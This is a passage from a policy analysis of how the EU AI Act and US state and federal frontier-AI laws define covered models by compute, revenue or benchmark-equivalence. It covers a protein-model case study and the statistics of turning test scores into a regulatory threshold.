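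If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision and hears its response. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, which would presumably include a finished model scoring well above its forecast. The Commission can still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

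### How a model leaves the class

The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that the level of capability that counts as high-impact can change, so a model can leave the class because other developers release better ones. On the performance reading, the California clause would have covered the distilled model discussed under SB 1047, but Article 51(1)(a) would not, because the model's performance was two years behind the leaders'.

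A model may stop meeting the definition before its provider can ask for a reassessment. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask after six months, and again six months after any refusal. It must give new reasons that have arisen since the decision, and progress by competitors could well be one. On the estimate given earlier, a model that equalled the leader would drop out of the leading group of late 2025 in four or five months, so its provider might have to wait a month or two before it could ask.

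A developer that notified because of its operation count is worse off, because Article 52 provides for no later reassessment. The developer can rebut the presumption only when it notifies, and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2024 is still above the threshold today, even if dozens of better models have appeared since. The Commission could release it by raising the threshold, but that would also release every other model in the same range.

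When a low-compute model falls out of the class, its developer no longer has to assess and reduce systemic risks. Point (b) is only a partial remedy, because it requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to point (a), and that standard rises as the most advanced models improve. The Commission would have a better case for keeping the model in the class if many people used it.

### The case for designating ESM3

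*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) applies the Act to ESM3, a protein model that general benchmarks would not pick out. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest, so users can design new proteins step by step. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, lets researchers download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and offers versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters through an online service that filters requests for safety.

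The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. The paper acknowledges that this judgement is subjective and based on the model's documentation; no experiments support it. Researchers also disagree about how much risk such tools add in general. Peppin and colleagues, whose 2025 work the paper cites, think current ones are unlikely to add much.

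Qureshi and colleagues want the Act to cover ESM3 but conclude that it does not currently appear to. The first obstacle is that only general-purpose models can be classed as posing systemic risk. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, and the Commission gives models built specifically for physical systems as an example of what falls outside the definition.

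ESM3 might still count as a general-purpose model. Another recital treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, as showing significant generality, and the Act doesn't specify whether generality within one field is enough. Under the guidelines, a model that fails the usual criterion is still general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 performs several, but all of them involve proteins.

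The paper's compute figure weakens its case further, because it appears to belong to a different version of the model. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version and report 771 billion tokens of training data, tokens being the small units into which developers divide data. A standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. With 1.4 billion parameters, one pass through the data takes about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. With 98 billion, it takes about 4.5 × 10^23, so the published figure would fit the largest version if it went through the data a little over twice. The smallest version would have needed about 15 passes to reach even 10^23 operations. If it had fewer, the version that anyone can run without a safety filter fails both parts of the Commission's usual test for a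 general-purpose model.

If the Commission nonetheless accepted ESM3 as general-purpose, the Annex XIII criteria would give mixed results.

| Criterion | ESM3 | Does it favour designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data | 1.4 to 98 billion parameters, 771 billion tokens | Weakly |
| Training compute | About 10^24 operations for the largest version | No, about a tenth of the threshold |
| Types of input and output | Biological sequences, which the annex names | Strongly |
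| Benchmarks, autonomy, tools | A leading protein design model in 2024, but not an autonomous one | Partly |
| Reach and registered users | No figures in the paper | Unknown |

Article 51(1)(b) also requires equivalence to the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 is a protein model and cannot answer exam questions, so comparing it on general benchmarks would be meaningless. The best argument for equivalence relies on the annex's reference to the state of the art for each type of input and output, which suggests comparing ESM3 with other protein models. But the state of the art changes, so the Commission would have to compare ESM3 with today's protein models rather than those of 2024.

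The largest version could therefore arguably be designated, but the case for designating the downloadable version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, is weak. Designation would also come late, because restricting access doesn't affect copies people already have. EvolutionaryScale would have until August 2027 to comply because it released ESM3 before August 2025.

Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would combine it with revised guidelines, which the Commission can issue on its own. They also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model that meets the Annex XIII criteria even if it isn't general-purpose. This would address the problem most directly, but it requires new legislation.

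### The record so far

The Commission's pages on these rules show no designation of a model below the threshold. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's page on that article links to the guidelines but not to a list. The Commission may still have designated such a model, since it informs the provider directly.

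The European Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act either. On 27 July 2026, its text of Article 51 still had the original 10^25 threshold and named no benchmarks. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect that month, left the article unchanged.

The Commission has done some of the preparation. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025) coordinated a pool of experts whose work on methods for classifying models informed the guidelines. The scientific panel is newer, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that its 60 members had held their first meeting by the time enforcement was about to begin in August 2026, a year after the duties first applied.

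## What do other laws use in place of an equivalence clause?

After the veto of SB 1047, American lawmakers kept its compute threshold of 10^26 operations but did not bring back the benchmark-equivalence clause. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on "frontier models", and two federal proposals use the same threshold. Lawmakers have added tests of a company's revenue or spending, a rule for counting later training, and regular reviews of the definition. None of these additions covers a model that uses fewer operations but performs as well as one above the threshold. New York came closest with a clause on distilled models, but repealed it in March 2026.

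### The definitions compared

California's SB 53 became the template. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that trains one must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report serious safety incidents to the state. If the company and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

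New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 was awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the other laws. Maldonado now counts SB 315 among three state statutes in this area and says its definition matches California's.

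In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). In July, they and four colleagues introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act. The bill tracker LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after the House referred it to two committees on 23 July.

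| Law or bill | Status | Models covered | Developers with the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Enacted September 2025 | Above 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first signed | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models |
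| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| SB 315, Illinois | Enacted 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Referred to committee, July 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |

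### New York's clause on distilled models

As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) covered any model that a developer made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model. The bill defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Its definition of a training method therefore included an equivalence test.

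This test had one advantage over the clause in SB 1047. The reference was the larger model that the developer had learned from, so both models existed and someone could run them side by side. But like SB 1047, the bill named no tests and set no margin for "similar".

The version Hochul signed was narrower because the New York State Senate had added a condition that the smaller model's compute must cost more than $5 million, counting only the final training run. At the rough price used earlier, $100 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations. The distilled model discussed under SB 1047 used a tenth of that, so it would not have been covered. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, asked how often companies would spend over $5 million on a distillation and also get capabilities similar to the original's.

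The clause had a larger gap in its definition of who had to comply. The act put its duties on "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A rival that distilled a leading model for $6 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. It would have had to make 17 such models before the act applied to it. In practice, the clause mostly covered leading companies' smaller versions of their own models.

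Regardless of cost, the clause did not cover a model distilled from an already distilled model, because the source model itself had to exceed 10^26 operations. It also did not cover a model that matched the leading ones through better algorithms and data, without using another model's outputs.

When Hochul signed the act, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" was open to that objection. The March amendments replaced New York's definition with California's, which removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost condition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Dropping the cost condition widened the act slightly, because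 a model above 10^26 operations now counts regardless of what the compute cost.

### Revenue and spending tests

The California legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A revenue test is a simple way to do that, because a company knows its revenue and an auditor can check it. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company's models can do, since a well-funded laboratory can train a leading model before it earns much.

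The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers by spending as well as revenue. A company is a large frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For very large frontier developers, the thresholds are revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Only these very large developers must hire a licensed outside organisation to assess how well they manage catastrophic risk.

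Three hypothetical companies show how much the choice of test matters. Company A is a laboratory with annual revenue of $20 million that has spent $2 billion on AI over three years. Company B is a software firm with annual revenue of $2 billion that has spent $600 million on AI over the same period. Both have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Company C has annual revenue of $1 billion and has spent $5 billion on AI. Its best model used only 5 × 10^24 operations but matches the leading companies' models.

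| | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Basic duties | No duties | Large developer |
| Company B | Large developer | Large developer | Basic duties |
| Company C | No duties | No duties | No duties |

Company A has no duties under the Great American AI Act draft because the draft counts a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue is above $50 million. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws have no such minimum. Company C is outside all three because each covers only developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold. The revenue and spending tests apply only to developers that have done so.

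### Should the law regulate developers instead?

A legislature could drop the compute threshold and regulate any company that spends more than a set amount on AI development. Much of what these laws require concerns the whole company, which must protect its models from theft, respond to incidents and manage the risks of using models internally. The same staff and systems usually do this work for several models. A spending test would also cover Company C. A developer could not escape regulation by training its next model more efficiently, and it could forecast its spending before training.

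Current laws do only part of what an equivalence clause would do. Under SB 53, a company that has once trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer, but its risk plan has to cover only its frontier models. If its next model is better than the last but was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, too few to count as a frontier model, the company doesn't have to include it in the plan or publish a transparency report for it. The act encourages the company to report incidents involving that model but doesn't require it to.

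A spending test with no compute threshold would still miss a small developer that distils a leading model for a few million dollars. It would also cover a company that spends heavily on AI for other purposes, such as recommending films. Regulating developers is therefore a reasonable way to deal with the first company to reach a dangerous capability, which will probably have spent a lot, but it does little about later companies that reach it cheaply.

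### Counting later training

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is above the threshold. A law that counted only the original run would not cover the model. The amended RAISE Act uses the same wording, and both federal texts have similar rules.

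The rule works less well when companies split the training. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases it openly, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The finished model is above the threshold, so it is a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold, and on the natural reading neither company qualifies. The same wording protects a small firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's very large model, which is presumably why it is there.

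The rule doesn't cover distillation either, because a new model trained on a stronger model's outputs is not a modification of that model. SB 53 also doesn't mention the operations used to generate synthetic data, though the EU AI Act's recital includes them.

### California's annual review

SB 53 allows for the possibility that its definition might become too narrow. One of its findings is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page that tracks these reports, listed none as filed.

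Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists several things the department must consider, three of which bear on whether it could recommend a benchmark test.

The department must consider whether people can tell, before they "train or deploy" a model, that the act will apply, and should aim for earlier determinations where possible. This favours operation counts, which a developer can plan in advance. The words "or deploy" still leave room for benchmarks that a developer runs after training and before release.

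It must also consider how complex the determination is, and aim for simpler ones. A benchmark test is more complex because someone must first make all the choices that SB 1047 left open, whereas a developer can compare an operation count with 10^26 in one step.

Outside verification is a less clear-cut criterion. The department should aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. Outsiders can run a benchmark on a publicly available model, but they can't observe how many operations went into training it, so they have to rely on the developer's figure, the chip supplier's records, or an estimate. They can't test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. This criterion therefore supports a benchmark test mainly for released models.

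These are factors to weigh, but they are in tension with the purpose of the review, which is to keep the definition applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". An operation count is easier to apply, but whether a model is at the frontier depends on what it can do. The department could recommend keeping the compute threshold as the main test and adding benchmarks as a second test after training. This would be more complicated than the present rule, but most developers above the threshold would know early whether the definition covers their models.

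The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes. If Congress adopted a threshold based only on compute, the department would have another reason not to recommend benchmarks.

The legislature doesn't have to adopt any recommendation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this can work in California, which passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, but would fail in Congress, where updating a law can take years even when people agree on the change. The advocacy group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers.

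The Great American AI Act draft would instead have the director of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommend new definitions to Congress each year from 2028. The draft's transparency rules would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, so Congress would receive only two or three sets of recommendations before then. New York's amended act (New York State Senate, 2026) is looser still. It requires an office in the Department of Financial Services to report each year from 2028, including "recommended updates to this article, if any".

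### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security change the definition by amending its compute, revenue and spending thresholds through regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but section 3(f) only allows the Under Secretary to "increase" them.

This fits badly with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must set each threshold so that the definitions include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Greater algorithmic efficiency is usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as estimated, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with about a tenth of the compute by the first two-year review.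 The Under Secretary could find that such a model was dangerous and still have no power to cover it. Raising the threshold to exclude harmless models would also exclude any dangerous ones in the same compute range.

A sensible reason for the restriction is that a company planning a large investment might not want an official to be able to extend the law to it at short notice. The bill already partly addresses this concern, since a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. Congress could have allowed decreases on the same terms.

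The bill's emergency powers have the same limit. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or release of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The Secretary could not use this power against an equally dangerous model below the threshold, because that model is not a frontier model.

States might not be able to fill the gap. According to the summary, the bill would stop them from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The summary cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill targets. A state law that used an equivalence clause to apply similar duties to efficient models would probably be banned too, unless a court decided that "frontier AI" meant only models above the federal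 threshold.

### Defining frontier models by capability

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by performance. The term covered large general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. But the order set no minimum score, and the duty to report would depend on compute until the Commerce Department chose other technical conditions.

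Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI develop a capability-based definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly. CAISI would look at the capabilities that create the risks these laws address, whereas SB 1047's equivalence clause looked at general performance. A model that was mediocre overall but unusually good at planning cyberattacks could qualify under CAISI's definition.

Maldonado also wants the category to stay relatively small. These two aims may conflict for the same reason that a fixed reference covers more developers every year. Congress would have to tell CAISI which aim comes first and decide whether CAISI's definition takes effect directly or is only advisory, as in the Great American AI Act draft.

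Under both federal texts, an organisation applying for a licence to assess developers would have to submit a plan listing the benchmarks and methods it would use and explaining how it would keep them up to date. It would lose its licence if advances in technology made its methods obsolete. The organisation would use these benchmarks to help judge how well a developer manages its risks, but only after the developer had qualified by compute, revenue and, in the FRONTIER Act, spending.

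## How can test scores be turned into a finding of similar performance?

To apply a benchmark-equivalence clause, a regulator has to combine a model's test scores into one result, compare it with a reference model's result, and decide how large a shortfall still counts as similar. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, explain how to do the first two steps under the EU AI Act. They wrote it as part of the Joint Research Centre's pool of experts, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. The proposal allows no shortfall, although several models in its own example score too close to the threshold for the tests to distinguish those above it from those below.

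### From four test scores to one number

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on four benchmarks and estimated a few missing scores. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can each take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems in a mathematics set, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. They also recommend two agent benchmarks but left them out of the example.

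Adding up raw scores can mislead, because a five-point lead means more on a test where most models score about the same than on one where scores vary widely. The method therefore standardises the scores on each benchmark by subtracting the 33 models' average from each score and dividing the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.

The next step is principal component analysis, a way of finding the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. With only two benchmarks, each model would be a dot on a chart, with one score along the bottom and the other up the side. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, so the dots form a long cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the line along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line is its overall score. The same method works with four benchmarks,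 where the chart has four dimensions. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability.

For a model that scores x on a benchmark, the calculation is

Score = sum over the benchmarks of v × (x − m) / s

where m is the benchmark's average, s is its standard deviation and v is its weight in the first component. Once the regulator has fixed these three numbers for each benchmark, the formula simplifies to

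Score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A score of zero is the average of the 33 models. For their example, Hobbhahn and colleagues put the line at OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, 73.5% on MMLU-Pro, 47.6% on MATH-level-5 and 90.2% on HumanEval:

3.27 × 0.439 + 2.60 × 0.735 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.98

Their published figure is 0.99, because they rounded the weights for printing. Eight of the other 32 models score higher.

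They chose GPT-4o as the reference model arbitrarily, but this choice matters more than anything else in the method. They suggest that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. If the threshold were set at o1-preview, an early version of o1 that scored 2.79, only one model in the example would be above it.

GPQA-diamond has the largest weight in the formula because scores vary least on it, so each point counts for more. Once the scores are standardised, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggest averaging the four scores as a simpler alternative. On their data, this puts the same eight models above GPT-4o. Developers could check the average much more easily, so a regulator would need a good reason to prefer the full formula.

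A weighted average would give the regulator a lot of influence over close cases, because the regulator would choose the weights. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, averages 63.5% against GPT-4o's 63.8%. It scores higher in mathematics and lower on the other three tests. If the regulator raised the weight of mathematics from 25% to 30% and lowered the others equally, Mistral Large would have the higher average.

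### Screening out weaker models

Running every test on every model would be expensive, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose screening models in steps. A developer first runs MMLU-Pro and can stop if its model scores below 65%. Otherwise, it runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with pass marks of 40% and 45% respectively. It has to run the remaining tests, including the expensive ones for agents, only if the model passes this screening. The percentages are illustrative.

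In the example, the first step removes 19 of the 33 models. The proposal doesn't make clear whether failing one of the next two tests is enough to eliminate a model. If it is, three more drop out. The remaining 11 include all eight models that score above GPT-4o, so the screening saves most of the work without losing any of those eight.

Stopping early could still miss an unusual model. Suppose a model scores 64% on MMLU-Pro, 70% on GPQA-diamond, 95% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval. The formula gives it about 2.8, level with o1-preview, but its developer would have stopped after the first test.

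### Comparing the scores with training compute

The example also shows how often performance and compute give different results. The approximation used earlier for ESM3, 6 × parameters × training tokens, gives a rough operation count for models whose developers publish both figures. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another study from the expert pool, uses the same approximation. The approximation also reproduces an example from the Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

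The parameter and token counts below are the developers' own. Qwen comes from Alibaba, a Chinese company.

| Model | Score | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Above GPT-4o's score? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |

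The compute threshold and the benchmark line give opposite results for all three models. Llama 3.1 405B used more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and scored much lower. Under the EU AI Act, only Llama is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. If GPT-4o were the official reference, Meta could use the benchmark result to rebut that presumption, and the Commission would have grounds to look at the other two models.

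These estimates cover only the main training run. Qwen2.5-72B would cross the threshold if other training added about 30%. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so the smaller number is the right one for estimating operations. Using the total would give 6 × 10^25 operations and wrongly put the model above the threshold.

The benchmark comparison can be made without knowing the reference model's compute, which OpenAI hasn't published for GPT-4o. But it requires reliable test runs, and some in the example are bad. DeepSeek-R1 ranks near the bottom because its run failed. Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, is listed with scores of 73% on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview, and 8% on MMLU-Pro. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the example as a proof of concept and say a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

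### How much of a gap is chance?

Mistral Large scores 0.94, which is 0.05 below GPT-4o. Four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond would have put it above the line.

A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. Models also vary their answers when asked the same question again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays for these reasons. For questions marked right or wrong it is

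SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so GPT-4o's 43.9% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Multiplied by the weight of 3.27, that is 0.12 on the overall scale, more than twice the gap between the two models. The other three tests add little to this.

Mistral Large's score has a similar standard error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two models' GPQA-diamond scores is √2 times as large, or about 5 points.

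Comparing the models' answers question by question reduces this error. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. GPT-4o answered about 87 of the 198 questions correctly and Mistral Large about 83. If both were right on 62 of the same questions, then GPT-4o alone was right on 25 and Mistral Large alone on 21, and only these 46 questions affect the difference. Its standard error would then fall to about 3.4 points. If the models' successes had been unrelated, exactly one model would have been right on about 97 questions, which gives the 5-point standard error.

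Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models in pairs on many benchmarks and found that the error of a paired difference is usually about the same as the error of one model's score. For GPQA-diamond, that error is 3.5 points, close to the one in the made-up example.

Repeating the test also reduces error. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend averaging three runs on most of their benchmarks, while Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-diamond. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, three runs reduce the standard error of one model's score by about a quarter. Even unlimited runs would reduce it by only 42%, because they don't change the sample of questions. Repetition helps more with a paired comparison, where most of the remaining error comes from models' answers varying between runs. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, pairing reduces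 the error of the difference between two models' scores from 6 points to 4, and pairing plus repetition reduces it to 1 or 2.

A regulator can pair the two models' answers only if it has the reference model's answer to every question. If it publishes only a threshold such as 0.99, the threshold includes any luck in the reference model's original run. The regulator should therefore keep the reference model's answers, and preferably the model itself.

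The proposed tests for agents would be even less precise. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. If a model solves half of those 50 tasks, its score has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

### Setting a margin and deciding who bears the doubt

An equivalence margin is the largest shortfall that the law treats as similar performance. Without a margin, a model exactly as good as the reference would be covered about half the time, by chance. With a margin of 0.20 on the scale used here, a model could score about two points lower than GPT-4o on all four tests, or six points lower on GPQA-diamond alone, and still count as similar.

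The law also needs a rule for results that are too uncertain to show whether the model is within the margin. It could ignore the uncertainty and use the measured difference. It could require the regulator to show that the model is within the margin, which gives the developer the benefit of the doubt. Or it could require the developer to show that the model falls short by more than the margin.

The table applies these rules with a margin of 0.20 and an assumed standard error of 0.12 for each difference, following Wang's rule of thumb. The 95% interval, which is the range of true differences that fit the result reasonably well, therefore extends about 0.24 on either side of the measured difference. Nova Pro is an Amazon model.

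| Model | Difference from GPT-4o | 95% interval | Covered on the measured difference? | Covered if the regulator must prove similarity? | Covered unless the developer disproves it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.12 | −0.12 to +0.35 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Large | −0.05 | −0.29 to +0.18 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nova Pro | −0.25 | −0.49 to −0.02 | No | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.47 | −0.71 to −0.23 | No | No | No |

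If the regulator must prove similarity, these tests are too imprecise for a margin of 0.20. Even a model that tied exactly with GPT-4o would not be found similar, because its interval would extend to −0.24, beyond the margin. The regulator would need a wider margin or a more precise test. Halving the error by adding questions would take four times as many questions.

The rule also affects how carefully developers test. A developer that has to disprove similarity has a reason to pay for more questions and runs, because a wide interval keeps its model covered. If uncertain results count in the developer's favor, it is better off with a small, noisy test. A law also shouldn't treat the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof of similarity, because a short enough test will rarely find a significant difference.

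The EU AI Act in effect chooses between these rules by compute, since a borderline model gets the benefit of the doubt only if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

### Is the ranking robust?

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their method by changing the data and checking how much the ranking of models moved. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair before and after the change. Tau is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs reverse their order as keep it.

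| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 points added to each score | 0.97 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.82 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 10 of the 33 models removed | 0.99 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

The paper gives both 0.72 and 0.82 for the 10-point noise. Only 0.82 is possible with 33 models and no ties, because the models form 528 pairs and the number of reversed pairs must be a whole number.

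They call the tests preliminary but conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. The results show that the weights hardly depend on which models are in the data. But Kendall's tau counts every pair equally, while an equivalence clause depends only on which models are above the line. If Mistral Large and GPT-4o swapped places and nothing else changed, tau would be 0.996, but Mistral Large's legal status would change. With the smallest noise they tried, that swap would happen about 39% of the time. A more useful test would report how often each model crosses the line.

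### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The method of Hobbhahn and colleagues needs every model to take the same tests, or someone has to fill in the missing scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this. It grew out of the scale that Ho and colleagues built, and it assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D. As C increases, the score rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off near 100%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from published scores, as described in its *Methodology*, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

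In an example from Epoch AI, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model with an index of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. So if one developer reports 59% on WeirdML and another reports 72% on ARC-AGI, then under the index, these results are evidence that the two models have equal ability.

This would suit a law with a fixed reference, because officials could replace old tests with harder ones and still compare new models with the original reference. Epoch AI also publishes a 90% interval for each model, so a regulator could directly apply any of the rules for handling uncertainty.

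Six models appear in both the proposal's example and Ho and colleagues' listed results, though not always in the same settings. The two methods rank these models in the same order except for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus, which Ho and colleagues rate almost equally.

The index would need some changes before a law could rely on it. Epoch AI estimates everything together, so new results can change the index of a model that nobody has retested. Ho and colleagues point out that their method also gives a benchmark double weight if someone splits it into two similar halves. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index uses each model's best score across different settings, which favours models tested in more ways. A regulator could deal with these problems by freezing the data for a fixed period and specifying one setting for each test.

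### What a single number leaves out

In the proposal's example, the first component explains 69% of the variation in standardised scores, the second 18% and the third 6%. If the four tests were uncorrelated, the first would explain little more than 25%, so most of the difference between models lies along one line. Some of the remaining variation is error from the bad runs, and some is real specialisation.

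Larger datasets show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank models identically. The median is still 0.68 for pairs that test different subjects. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one component explains about half the variation in the data behind the index. A weaker second component distinguishes models that are good at working as agents but worse at vision and mathematics. The models that fit this profile best are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

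Researchers disagree about how many abilities underlie test scores. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found three with another that found one. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends Epoch AI's method to four abilities, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for models.

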